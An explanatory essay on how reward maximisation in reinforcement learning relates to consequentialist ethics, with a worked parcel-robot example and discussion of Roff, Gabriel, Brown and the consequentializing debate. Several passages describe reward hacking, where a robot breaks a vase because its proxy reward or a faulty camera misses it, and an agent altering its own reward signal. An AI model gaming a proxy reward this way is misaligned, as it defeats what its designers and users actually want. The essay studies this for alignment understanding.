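# Reward maximisation as consequentialism, and the alignment problems it raises

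## How reinforcement learning works and what consequentialism claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards that rate how things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Consequentialism is a family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends on its outcome. Both compare courses of action by their outcomes. This similarity interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers and users want. How close the similarity is depends on exactly how reinforcement learning and consequentialism are defined.

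### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The first two are the set of states the agent can be in and the set of actions it can take. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R assigns a number to each state-action pair (in some versions, to each state alone or to each whole step from one state to the next). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

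"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A modeller can still include as much of the past in the state as the problem needs. If it will matter later whether a vase broke, the state has to include the vase's condition. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, also covers the harder case in which the agent sees only part of the state, as when a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it. Such an agent has to act on its beliefs about what state it might be in.

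A policy, written π, is a rule that says what the agent does, or with what probabilities, in each state. An agent that follows a policy receives a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The first reward is counted in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite even if the agent runs forever. Discounting also gives more weight to early rewards, which generally encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance that it ends there.

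Because luck plays a part, the same policy can bring different returns on different runs. The quantity to maximise is therefore an average. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted return from each starting state:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

Here E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. There may be several optimal policies. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, there is at least one optimal policy that never randomises.

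The values of states under an optimal policy, written V⋆, obey a rule known as the Bellman equation:

V⋆(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γ · E[V⋆(s′)]

The value of a state is the highest total the agent can get by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. This makes it possible to solve small problems by working backwards from the end.

### A worked example

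Suppose a household robot has to fetch a parcel, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The careful route takes three steps and earns a reward of 5 at the third. The shortcut runs through a narrow hall to a side door. The door is open seven times in ten, and the robot then earns 8 at once. Otherwise it earns nothing and the attempt ends. Whether or not the door is open, the robot knocks over and breaks a vase in the hall.

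On the careful route, the state just before the last step is worth 5. The state before that is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the start is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The shortcut is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6. If the reward function contains nothing about the vase, the optimal policy takes the shortcut and breaks the vase every time.

If the designer subtracts a penalty c whenever the vase breaks, the shortcut is worth 5.6 − c. Taking the shortcut always breaks the vase at the first step, so the penalty is not discounted.

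| Penalty for the vase | Value of the shortcut | Value of the careful route | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.6 | 4.05 | shortcut |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.05 | shortcut |
| 1.55 | 4.05 | 4.05 | either |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.05 | careful route |

A penalty of 1 for breaking the vase lowers the shortcut's return but doesn't change the robot's behaviour. The robot goes round only if the penalty c is above 1.55, the gap between the shortcut's return of 5.6 and the longer route's 4.05. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability q, its expected return is q(5.6 − c) + (1 − q)4.05. This is linear in q, so the robot maximises its return by always taking the shortcut or never taking it, except when c is exactly 1.55 and every value of q gives the same return.

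The threshold also depends on features unrelated to the vase, such as the discount factor γ and how often the side door is open. With γ = 1, the careful route is worth 5, and any penalty above 0.6 protects the vase. With γ = 0.5, the careful route is worth only 1.25, and the penalty has to exceed 4.35. If the side door were open only half the time, the shortcut would be worth 4, and the robot would spare the vase without any penalty.

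### Learning from reward

This arithmetic relied on known probabilities and rewards. When both are known and the problem is small, a computer can find an optimal policy by dynamic programming, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to every state. Reinforcement learning is for cases where the probabilities or rewards are unknown, or the problem is large. The agent tries actions and learns from what it observes. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that the agent works from samples of states, actions, rewards and next states, without a full description of the environment.

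One family of methods estimates values. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for the shortcut and η is 0.1. A first success, with reward 8, raises the estimate to 0.8. A failure on the second try lowers it to 0.72. Over many tries the estimate climbs and then hovers around 5.6. The robot must sometimes choose the route it currently rates lower, or it might never discover that the rating was wrong.

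A second family of methods adjusts the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network, and training shifts its parameters to raise the expected return. Developers commonly train language models this way. In GRPO, one widely used algorithm, the model produces a group of answers to the same question, often about eight. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then makes above-average answers more probable and the others less so.

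Training aims for an optimal policy but may not reach it. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on an inferior policy with no outward sign of having done so. The term "reward maximiser" therefore describes a mathematical ideal, and it describes a trained system only to the extent that training worked.

### Where the rewards come from

Somebody has to supply the rewards, and in a few domains a designer can write them down directly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for winning positions, −1 for losing ones and 0 for everything else captures what the player wants, if one ignores draws. Having a queen earns no reward, because players care about it only as a means to winning. Nobody has a comparable formula for most tasks, such as writing a good summary or giving sound medical advice.

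People now give those tasks to language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict text from a very large collection, which is called pretraining, and then trains it further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, and mentions crowd workers who help by choosing between responses. Reinforcement learning is part of this later stage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses it to train its reasoning models, which can produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. The MDP fits language models fairly well. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the reward usually comes only at the end, for the response as a whole.

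One source of reward is a second model that has learned to imitate human judgement. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

probability that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick the first response about 73% of the time. Once the scores fit the raters' choices, developers train the language model to maximise them. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant, another AI model compares the responses, sometimes using a written list of principles.

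In mathematics and programming, the reward can come more directly from an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Reward models apply almost anywhere, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), but they depend on preference data and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Developers increasingly combine the two.

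Rubrics sit between the two. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with a list of weighted criteria. A grading model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all the positive weights. A medical question might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication, and −4 for stating a wrong dose. A response that advises emergency care but states a wrong dose would score (5 − 4) / (5 + 3), or 0.125. The training objective is the average of this reward over prompts and responses, an expected return in which the whole response counts as a single action. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because training can otherwise overfit to the reward function, as Murphy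 notes.

### True reward and proxy reward

Each of these methods produces a proxy reward, which the agent is trained or told to maximise. The true reward represents what the designer wants. The two can coincide in chess, but in most other settings they differ somewhere. Van Roy expects them to differ for any reward function for a complex environment, whether a person wrote it or a program inferred it from data. Plesner and colleagues make the same distinction in their account of grading. They posit an "oracle" that would judge every response correctly on every criterion, call it unattainable, and treat both human annotators and AI graders as imperfect approximations to it.

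How much harm a mistake in the proxy does depends on whether it changes the robot's choice. Suppose the vase's owner would count breaking it as a loss of 3. Under the true reward, the careful route is then worth 4.05 and the shortcut 2.6. The robot still takes the shortcut if its proxy has no penalty for breaking the vase, or a penalty of 1. Scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designer did not want is called reward hacking. A penalty of 2 would also be inaccurate, but the robot would take the careful route, which the owner prefers.

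The reward signal is the number that reaches the learning process, and it can be wrong even when the reward function is right. Suppose the penalty is 3, as the owner would wish, but the robot's training relies on a camera that misses half the breakages. The average deduction falls to 1.5, so the shortcut scores 4.1 against 4.05 for the alternative, and the robot breaks the vase again.

### Acts, outcomes, duties and rights

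The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* defines act-consequentialism as the view that an act is right ultimately because no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the ranking applies to the act's prospect, meaning its possible outcomes together with their probabilities. The definition leaves open what makes one outcome rank above another, and different answers give different theories.

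Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. The version that goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century ranks outcomes only by how intense and how lasting their pleasures and pains are, whoever feels them. An agent must always bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Ethical egoism is also a form of act-consequentialism, but it ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, so consequentialism itself does not require altruism or the view that pleasure is what makes outcomes good.

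An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how these views differ. You are in moderate pain and own two painkilling tablets, and you would need both because you have built up a tolerance. Two strangers are in equal pain, and one tablet would cure each of them. A utilitarian concludes that you must give the tablets away, because that relieves twice as much pain. An egoist concludes that you should keep them. Common moral opinion is that you may do either, since giving them away would be kind but keeping them would not be wrong. Philosophers call this sort of permission an agent-centred option.

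But common opinion also contains restrictions on what we may do to bring about good results. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking a promise of his own. If broken promises are bad, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his if he only wants to minimise their number. Most people think he should keep his word. Deontological theories take judgements like this seriously and hold that duties and rights require or forbid some acts, at least partly independently of how much good would result. The classic example is Immanuel Kant's ethics, in which the test for a principle is whether we could rationally will it to be a universal law.

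Rights are similarly hard to reduce to a total. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes them as claims that individuals hold against collectives, marking out things nobody may do to those individuals. He cites Ronald Dworkin, for whom rights are "trumps" over considerations of general utility, and Robert Nozick, for whom they are "side-constraints", limits within which a person may pursue whatever is best. Bentham's utilitarianism permits killing an innocent person if that makes the total of pleasure over pain even slightly higher, whereas a side-constraint against killing forbids it whatever the total.

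Verdicts like that are the main reason few philosophers accept utilitarianism in its original form. Many of its critics are still drawn to the idea behind it, that it cannot be right to choose a worse outcome over a better one. Philippa Foot, one of those critics, considered this idea one of the main sources of the theory's appeal. Some philosophers judge acts by whether they conform to the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. This view is called rule-consequentialism, and the "act" in "act-consequentialism" excludes it.

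A deontologist can still consider outcomes and take the best of the permitted options, but only after ruling out the forbidden ones. A side-constraint against breaking other people's property would rule out the robot's shortcut before anyone compared 5.6 with 4.05.

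## In what sense maximising expected reward is consequentialist

### Three senses of "consequentialist"

Writers on AI use "consequentialist" for three different properties. One is following an optimal policy, which makes an agent a maximiser.

A reward function can also be consequentialist. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines such a function as one that depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The paper contrasts this with a deontological objective, which scores the agent's actions directly. Developers use a deontological objective when they train a system to imitate what people do.

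The remaining property concerns how the agent chooses. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. An agent that reasons this way is a planner, meaning that it does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers.

Three versions of the parcel robot each lack exactly one of these properties. One of them, the cautious robot, earns reward only for delivering the parcel. It predicts what could happen on each route and picks the route with the best worst-case result. The careful route is certain to return 4.05, while the shortcut might return nothing, so the robot takes the careful route even though the shortcut has a higher expected return of 5.6.

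The rule-bound robot loses 3 points for turning into the hall, even if someone has moved the vase to safety. It predicts how both routes will go, compares their expected rewards (2.6 and 4.05), and takes the careful route. It plans and maximises expected reward, but part of that reward depends on the action itself rather than its consequences.

The reflex robot earns reward only for delivery. Through long trial and error, it has learned a single instruction, to turn into the hall. This policy is optimal because it earns 5.6, the most of any available policy, but the robot stores no probabilities and predicts nothing.

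| Robot | Maximises expected return | Reward depends only on outcomes | Plans by predicting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | no | yes | yes |
| Rule-bound | yes | no | yes |
| Reflex | yes | yes | no |

Any two of the properties can hold without the third, so none of them implies another.

Reflexes and plans can produce the same behaviour while the environment stays the same. If the owner bricks up the side door, a planner that is told about it will change its route, while the reflex robot will keep turning into the hall and earning nothing. Arbital calls systems like the reflex robot "pseudoconsequentialist". Its examples include a program that wins at Pong by repeating moves that won before, and a rat that has learned the turns of a maze.

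Whether an objective is consequentialist or deontological depends on what counts as an outcome. Marklund and colleagues allow an outcome to be a whole sequence of observations, and they count reward models learned from human choices as consequentialist. A rubric that deducts points for stating a wrong dose is harder to classify, because it scores an act if the answer is treated as the model's act, but an outcome if the text the patient reads is treated as part of the outcome. Some philosophers use this freedom in defining outcomes to rewrite duties as rankings of outcomes.

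### What an optimal agent has to know

The reflex robot can do without knowledge of its environment because it has only one short task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at many long tasks can't. They considered agents that receive a goal made up of as many as n subgoals, to be achieved in order. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can observe its choices across enough such goals can then work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

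√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often the side door is open, and asks a robot to bring about one of two results over 100 visits: the door is open at most k times, or more than k times. The robot's first move must show which result it is aiming for. A competent robot aims for "more than k" when k is 40 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches near k = 70, so the experimenter can infer that the door is open about 70% of the time. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.22 when n is 11, and to 0.07 when n is 101.

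By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step. Their main theorem covers agents that never randomise and can fully observe their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions, although the proof for randomising agents requires δ to be below one half.

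None of this proves that a capable agent plans. An agent could instead look up its actions in an enormous table with a response for every goal and situation. The table would contain the same information, but the agent would not use it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues show that the policy encodes a model of the world, but leave open whether the agent plans with it.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They found that the agent had learned to plan without an explicit world model, meaning a built-in component for predicting what its moves would do. They trained simple classifiers to read from its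 internal activity where it would later move and push each box, which showed that it formed routes and replaced those that would not work. They could also steer the agent's behaviour by altering a plan inside the network.

### Roff's argument and Gabriel's weaker claim

Roff (2020) argued in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a reinforcement learning agent is like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by how much pleasure it brings about. Some of her four premises are stronger than others.

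Roff begins by comparing the source of value in reinforcement learning and utilitarianism. A reinforcement learner receives its reward from the environment and cannot change its goal, just as a chess player cannot add a row to the board. Utilitarians likewise believe that the good exists independently of the agent, who should act in accordance with it. But the reward is external because the mathematical model places it in the environment, while a utilitarian's good is external because it includes the good of everybody else.

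The next premise is that both maximise. Roff quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who write in their standard textbook that the agent's only objective is to maximise its total reward in the long run. An optimal policy does this by definition, but not every trained agent does.

Roff then compares a policy to the decision procedure of act utilitarianism, which she reads as telling people to choose by comparing the utility of every available act. The reflex robot is a counterexample, because it has an optimal policy but acts without comparing any options.

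The last premise is that the classical utilitarian and the machine both need a non-moral signal of what is good, because defining the good in terms of itself would be circular. The utilitarian uses pleasure and pain, and the machine uses reward. This premise is too weak to justify the word "hedonistic", because it doesn't show that the signal is pleasure in both cases.

Roff anticipates the objection that mathematicians and moral philosophers mean different things by "utility". She replies that Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming drew on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and she traces their idea of utility back to Bentham. But this history doesn't determine what the word means now. A utility function can represent any consistent set of preferences, including those of someone who doesn't care about happiness.

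Roff's better evidence is that utilitarianism and reward maximisation go wrong in similar ways. Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they most enjoy while their real lives stood still. Someone who wants only pleasure has no reason to refuse it, and an agent that can alter its own reward signal has a similar reason to alter it. But both problems arise from maximising a signal that can stop matching what it was supposed to indicate, and an artificial agent's signal need not be pleasure for this to happen. Roff notes another difference: utilitarians count on education and fellow feeling to guide people, whereas the learner has only its reward and the instruction to maximise it.

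Gabriel quotes Roff's comparison but draws a more modest conclusion from it. He thinks designers will probably find it easier to align AI with moral theories that, like reinforcement learning, maximise something over time under uncertainty, such as act utilitarianism. He contrasts act utilitarianism with "satisficing" theories, which require only that people have enough of certain goods. For instance, an assistant might owe its users sufficient respect but not endless deference. Kantian ethics poses a different difficulty, because an agent would need to understand what a reason is and test it against hypothetical cases.

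Gabriel argues against the idea that engineers can first solve the technical problem of alignment and later load in whatever values people choose. If the method favours some values over others, solving the technical problem first could affect which values can be loaded later. His argument is safer than Roff's because it does not require reward to be pleasure. It is weaker where it infers that a moral theory similar in structure to reward maximisation is easier to align an agent with. The rule-bound robot maximised a reward that penalised an action, and the calculation was no harder. A designer who wanted a utilitarian robot, however, would have to measure the happiness of everyone it affected.

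### The parallel feature by feature

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that one can consistently accept some and reject others. A reward maximiser closely matches some of these claims, but matches others only if its designer builds it to.

Reward maximisation most resembles classic utilitarianism in that both require maximising. For a classic utilitarian, a satisfactory outcome is not enough if a better one is available, and a policy is optimal only if no other policy has higher expected reward. Reinforcement learning compares whole policies while act utilitarianism compares single acts, but this makes little difference in a Markov decision process. By the Bellman equation, an optimal policy takes the best action in every state, given that the agent will go on to act optimally.

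Reward maximisation and classic utilitarianism also both use sums. The return is a sum over time, and the classic utilitarian total is a sum over both time and people. Some consequentialists reject such sums. They hold, for example, that a world with a crime and its punishment can be better than a world with the crime alone, even though punishment on its own is bad. A reward function can capture this if the state records whether there was a crime, because the reward for punishing someone can then depend on it.

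An agent that maximises expected reward is neutral about risk. It values a certain reward of 50 the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing, and it prefers a 51% chance of 100 to either. A utilitarian who maximises expected happiness treats happiness the same way. The agent is risk-neutral only about reward, and may still be risk-averse about the things that earn it. If a robot's reward is the square root of the number of parcels it delivers, delivering 50 for certain gives a reward of about 7.1, while an even chance of delivering 100 or none gives an expected reward of 5, so the robot avoids the gamble. The claim that a rational agent must maximise expected value depends on axioms that some philosophers dispute.

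Under classic utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, whether an act is right depends on its actual consequences. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident. Buying the ticket was wrong if we judge it by its actual consequences, but right if we judge it by its likely ones. In reinforcement learning, policies are judged by the reward they can be expected to produce, so an optimal policy remains optimal after an unlucky run. Actual results still matter during training, because the agent learns what to expect from the rewards it happens to receive.

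Discounting is a bigger departure. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is fifty steps away counts for 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5, so the agent would rather have 1 unit now. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same reward would count for about 60. If the rewards stand for people's happiness, discounting conflicts with the classic view that similar benefits count equally whoever receives them, including people who do not exist yet. The conflict disappears if the discount factor is the probability that the process continues after each step. The later reward then counts for less because it might never arrive, and a utilitarian would scale it down for the same reason.

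A learner that maximises expected reward need not be an egoist, although people often describe it as maximising "its own" reward, because the reward function can record anybody's good. In the case of the two painkilling tablets, a reward function that counts only the agent's relief gives 1 for keeping them and 0 for giving them away, while one that counts everyone's relief gives 1 and 2. The same algorithm would keep the tablets under the first function, as an egoist would, and give them away under the second, as a utilitarian would.

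Utilitarians also distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all denied that people should calculate utility before every act. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules.

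Roff considers this division unstable. A utilitarian who follows a rule even when breaking it would be better seems to be worshipping the rule, and one who breaks it is back to judging acts. The division is easier to maintain in reinforcement learning. Designers judge a policy by its expected return, and the trained agent may follow that policy without calculating anything. If the policy is optimal, no other action in any state would raise the expected return, so this conflict does not arise until the environment changes. The reflex robot is therefore more like a utilitarian who lives by well-chosen habits than one who calculates.

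### Why reward need not be welfare

A reward function assigns numbers, and its definition doesn't limit what they measure. Designers have rewarded checkmate and code that passes its tests. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, in a passage Gabriel quotes, but they offer this as an analogy with biological systems.

We cannot tell from an agent's optimal behaviour whether its rewards are pleasures. Suppose a designer subtracts 10 from every reward in a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9. Every policy's return falls by 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100, so the same policies remain optimal. If positive rewards were pleasures and negative ones were pains, this change might make a pleasant existence miserable without changing how the agent behaves.

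A theory can be consequentialist without valuing welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is reasonable to call it consequentialist because it makes rightness depend only on consequences. The objective of a robot trained to maximise the number of goats would have the same form. Some consequentialists value knowledge, beauty, friendship or fairness for their own sake, and a designer could try to reward any of these. Reward maximisation therefore resembles consequentialism in form, but it shares the content of utilitarianism only if the reward function measures everyone's welfare.

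### Good, right, fitting and reasons

If reward is not pleasure, it might still stand for another ethical notion. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) consider four groups of notions. The first is whether acts are right or wrong, and the second is whether they are good or bad. The third is whether a response to a situation is fitting, which roughly means that the person gets things right. For example, donating to a medical charity because people are dying is fitting, but donating to look good is not. The fourth is whether facts are reasons for or against an act.

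Knoks and Slavkovik begin by treating reward as the agent's self-interest, so an action with a positive reward is good for the agent, at least locally. An action can be bad locally but good overall, as when paying a fare of 1 lets the agent collect 10 later. They count an action as right if it belongs to an optimal policy. They explain fittingness in the same way, which seems to lose the distinction they started from. The reflex robot takes the right action, but not because of anything that makes the action right.

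The reward signal cannot represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees and rightness does not. That leaves goodness and reasons, and neither fits perfectly. Going for a run is bad for you because it is uncomfortable and good for you because it improves your health, but a single number records only the balance. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as reasons to keep promises and reasons to avoid harm, and it is not obvious that they can always be added together.

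Knoks and Slavkovik then apply the same scheme to morality, which they think needs its own reward function. Rightness again comes from maximising goodness, as in act-consequentialism. They test the idea on three earlier proposals. In one, by David Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, and can ask before acting. The reward is 1 for baking if baking is ethical, 3 for killing if killing is ethical, and 0 for a wrong choice. If both possibilities are equally likely and asking carries no penalty, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first. If the agent asks and learns that killing is ethical, it goes on to kill three people, and according to the model this is the morally best thing to do.

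In another proposal, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts. It learned a second set of rewards from demonstrations of the desired play, including a penalty of about 0.97 for eating a ghost. Knoks and Slavkovik object that these rewards mix success in the game with moral penalties, which leaves no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral or immoral. This objection seems too strict. If eating ghosts were wrong, an agent that refrained would be acting rightly by many moral theories, however its designers had arranged its rewards.

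They prefer the approach of Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give the agent a separate reward function for each value and rank the values by importance. The agent first finds the policies that maximise the reward for the most important value, then uses the reward for the next value to choose among them. This allows an action to be good in one respect and bad in another, but the ranking is fixed, so it cannot account for values whose relative importance depends on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise might matter more than a child's welfare.

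## Whether rules and rights can be written as rewards

A ranking of outcomes can reflect a rule against breaking promises, even though the rule applies when breaking one would have good results. If an outcome includes everything that happens when an agent acts, it includes the breaking of the promise, and the ranking can place that outcome near the bottom. Philosophers call this consequentializing. Designers do much the same when they write a rule into a reward function as a penalty, and they run into similar difficulties.

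### Consequentializing a moral theory

To consequentialize a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that act-consequentialism gives the same verdicts as that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent violates no commandment above outcomes in which the agent violates one. Both theories say lying is wrong, the original because God forbids it and the counterpart because the agent could have brought about a higher-ranked outcome.

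The general recipe is to rank, in each situation, the outcomes of acts that the original theory permits above the outcomes of acts that it forbids. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore hold that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about which acts are right and wrong. Portmore's version, which Hurley quotes in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, is known as the deontic equivalence thesis ("deontic" refers to what is required, permitted or forbidden).

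Some moral theories need more than one ranking of outcomes. If broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, no ranking can favour Abe keeping his own promise over breaking it to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Consequentializers therefore give each agent a separate ranking. Abe's ranking puts the outcome in which he keeps his promise first, on the grounds that he is specially responsible for his own promises, while a bystander may rank it lower.

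Permissions need two rankings for the same agent. In the case of the two painkilling tablets, one theory ranks outcomes twice, once by the good of other people and once by everyone's good, with the agent's own share counted ten times. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher both times. Keeping the tablets scores 0 on the first ranking and 10 on the second, while giving them away scores 2 on each, so both acts are permissible. A single reward function could permit both only if their returns were exactly equal, and even a tiny bonus for one would make the other wrong.

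### Theories that resist

If the recipe worked for every theory, calling a theory consequentialist would tell us nothing about it. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) avoids this with a stricter definition, which counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds under which the right acts in every situation are those whose outcomes rank highest. He proves that this definition is equivalent to three conditions and, for each condition, finds familiar theories that violate it.

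Agent neutrality is the condition that whether a world is right to choose does not depend on who is choosing. A theory of rights as side-constraints breaks this condition. If one of us is going to violate a right, each of us must choose the world in which the other does it. A consequentializer might reply that we share a goal, as two runners both have the goal of winning. Brown answers that our choices do not determine how my outcomes rank against yours, so many rankings fit equally well and there is no single thing we all ought to maximise.

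Brown's definition also requires that at least one available act be right in every situation. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights may imply that every option is wrong when each violates somebody's right.

The remaining condition, dominance, is that if one world is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one is never right while the right one is still available. Brown gives the example of a theory that violates this condition, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. Suppose the options are worth 100, 80 and 120. The threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right.

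Defenders of the equivalence thesis have answers, but each requires a concession. They can allow a separate ranking for each agent, but then they give up the idea of one good for all. Dreier says that theories that allow inescapable wrongdoing are implausible, which protects the thesis by narrowing the range of theories it covers. Brown himself doubts that "consequentialism" has one correct definition, so his proof shows how much a definition must include before it rules out any theory.

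### Same verdicts, different reasons

Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, grants the equivalence thesis but sees no reason for a committed deontologist to accept the counterpart theory. Moral theories are supposed to explain why acts are wrong, as well as identify which acts are wrong. A Kantian may object to an act because it fails to respect someone as an end in themselves, whereas the counterpart theory explains the wrongness only by the low rank of the outcome. Schroeder also points to Frances Kamm's view that constraints rest on people's inviolability. No act can raise or lower this status, so a ranking of outcomes can include violations but not inviolability itself.

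E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made an older form of the objection, that the counterpart gets the explanation backwards. Even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break them. Consequentializers can reply that our duty to respect people explains why we should prefer outcomes in which we do not use them, and that this preference explains why using them is wrong. This reply keeps respect in the explanation but adds a step that a Kantian does not need.

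A theory that has to fit into one ranking also loses the distinction between how good an act's result is and whether the act is permitted. Schroeder describes acts that are "better-but-wrong", such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. A deontologist can say that the result was good and the act was still forbidden. In a single ranking, the act comes at best just below the least good permitted act, where it looks much like giving slightly too little to charity.

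Hurley calls the worry about explanation legitimate but sets it aside to attack the equivalence. Kantian and Aristotelian ethics judge acts partly by the agent's reasons. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who pays for his coffee just as a decent customer does. Both perform the right action, but only the customer acts rightly. A ranking that ignores their reasons misses this difference, and Hurley argues that one that includes them just restates the original theory. This argument depends largely on whether "acting rightly" is a verdict on the act or on the person, which philosophers dispute.

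### A reward function for every policy

In reinforcement learning the recipe is even easier to follow. Take any fixed policy π that never randomises, and define a reward function that pays 1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

An agent that follows π earns a reward of 1 at every step, which is the maximum. Its return in an endless task is 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Departing from π once, at step t, lowers the return by at least 2γᵗ, so π is the only optimal policy. This holds whether π makes a robot deliver parcels, drive in circles or smash every vase it finds.

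Knowing only that an agent maximises some reward function therefore tells us nothing about how it will behave. Suppose engineers have watched the parcel robot take the careful route a hundred times. One reward function of this kind makes the careful route optimal on the next trip too. If the state includes a count of trips, another reward function makes it optimal to turn into the hall on trip 101. Both fit everything the engineers have seen. The engineers can predict what the robot will do only if they restrict the reward function in advance, for instance by assuming that it depends only on deliveries and breakages. They would then expect the robot to change its route if the side door jammed.

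This reward function is not limited by any of Brown's conditions because it doesn't have to assign consistent values to outcomes. Each agent can have a different function, and the same outcome can earn 1 in one state and −1 in another. The theory that requires 80% of the best is not a problem either, since the state can include the list of options.

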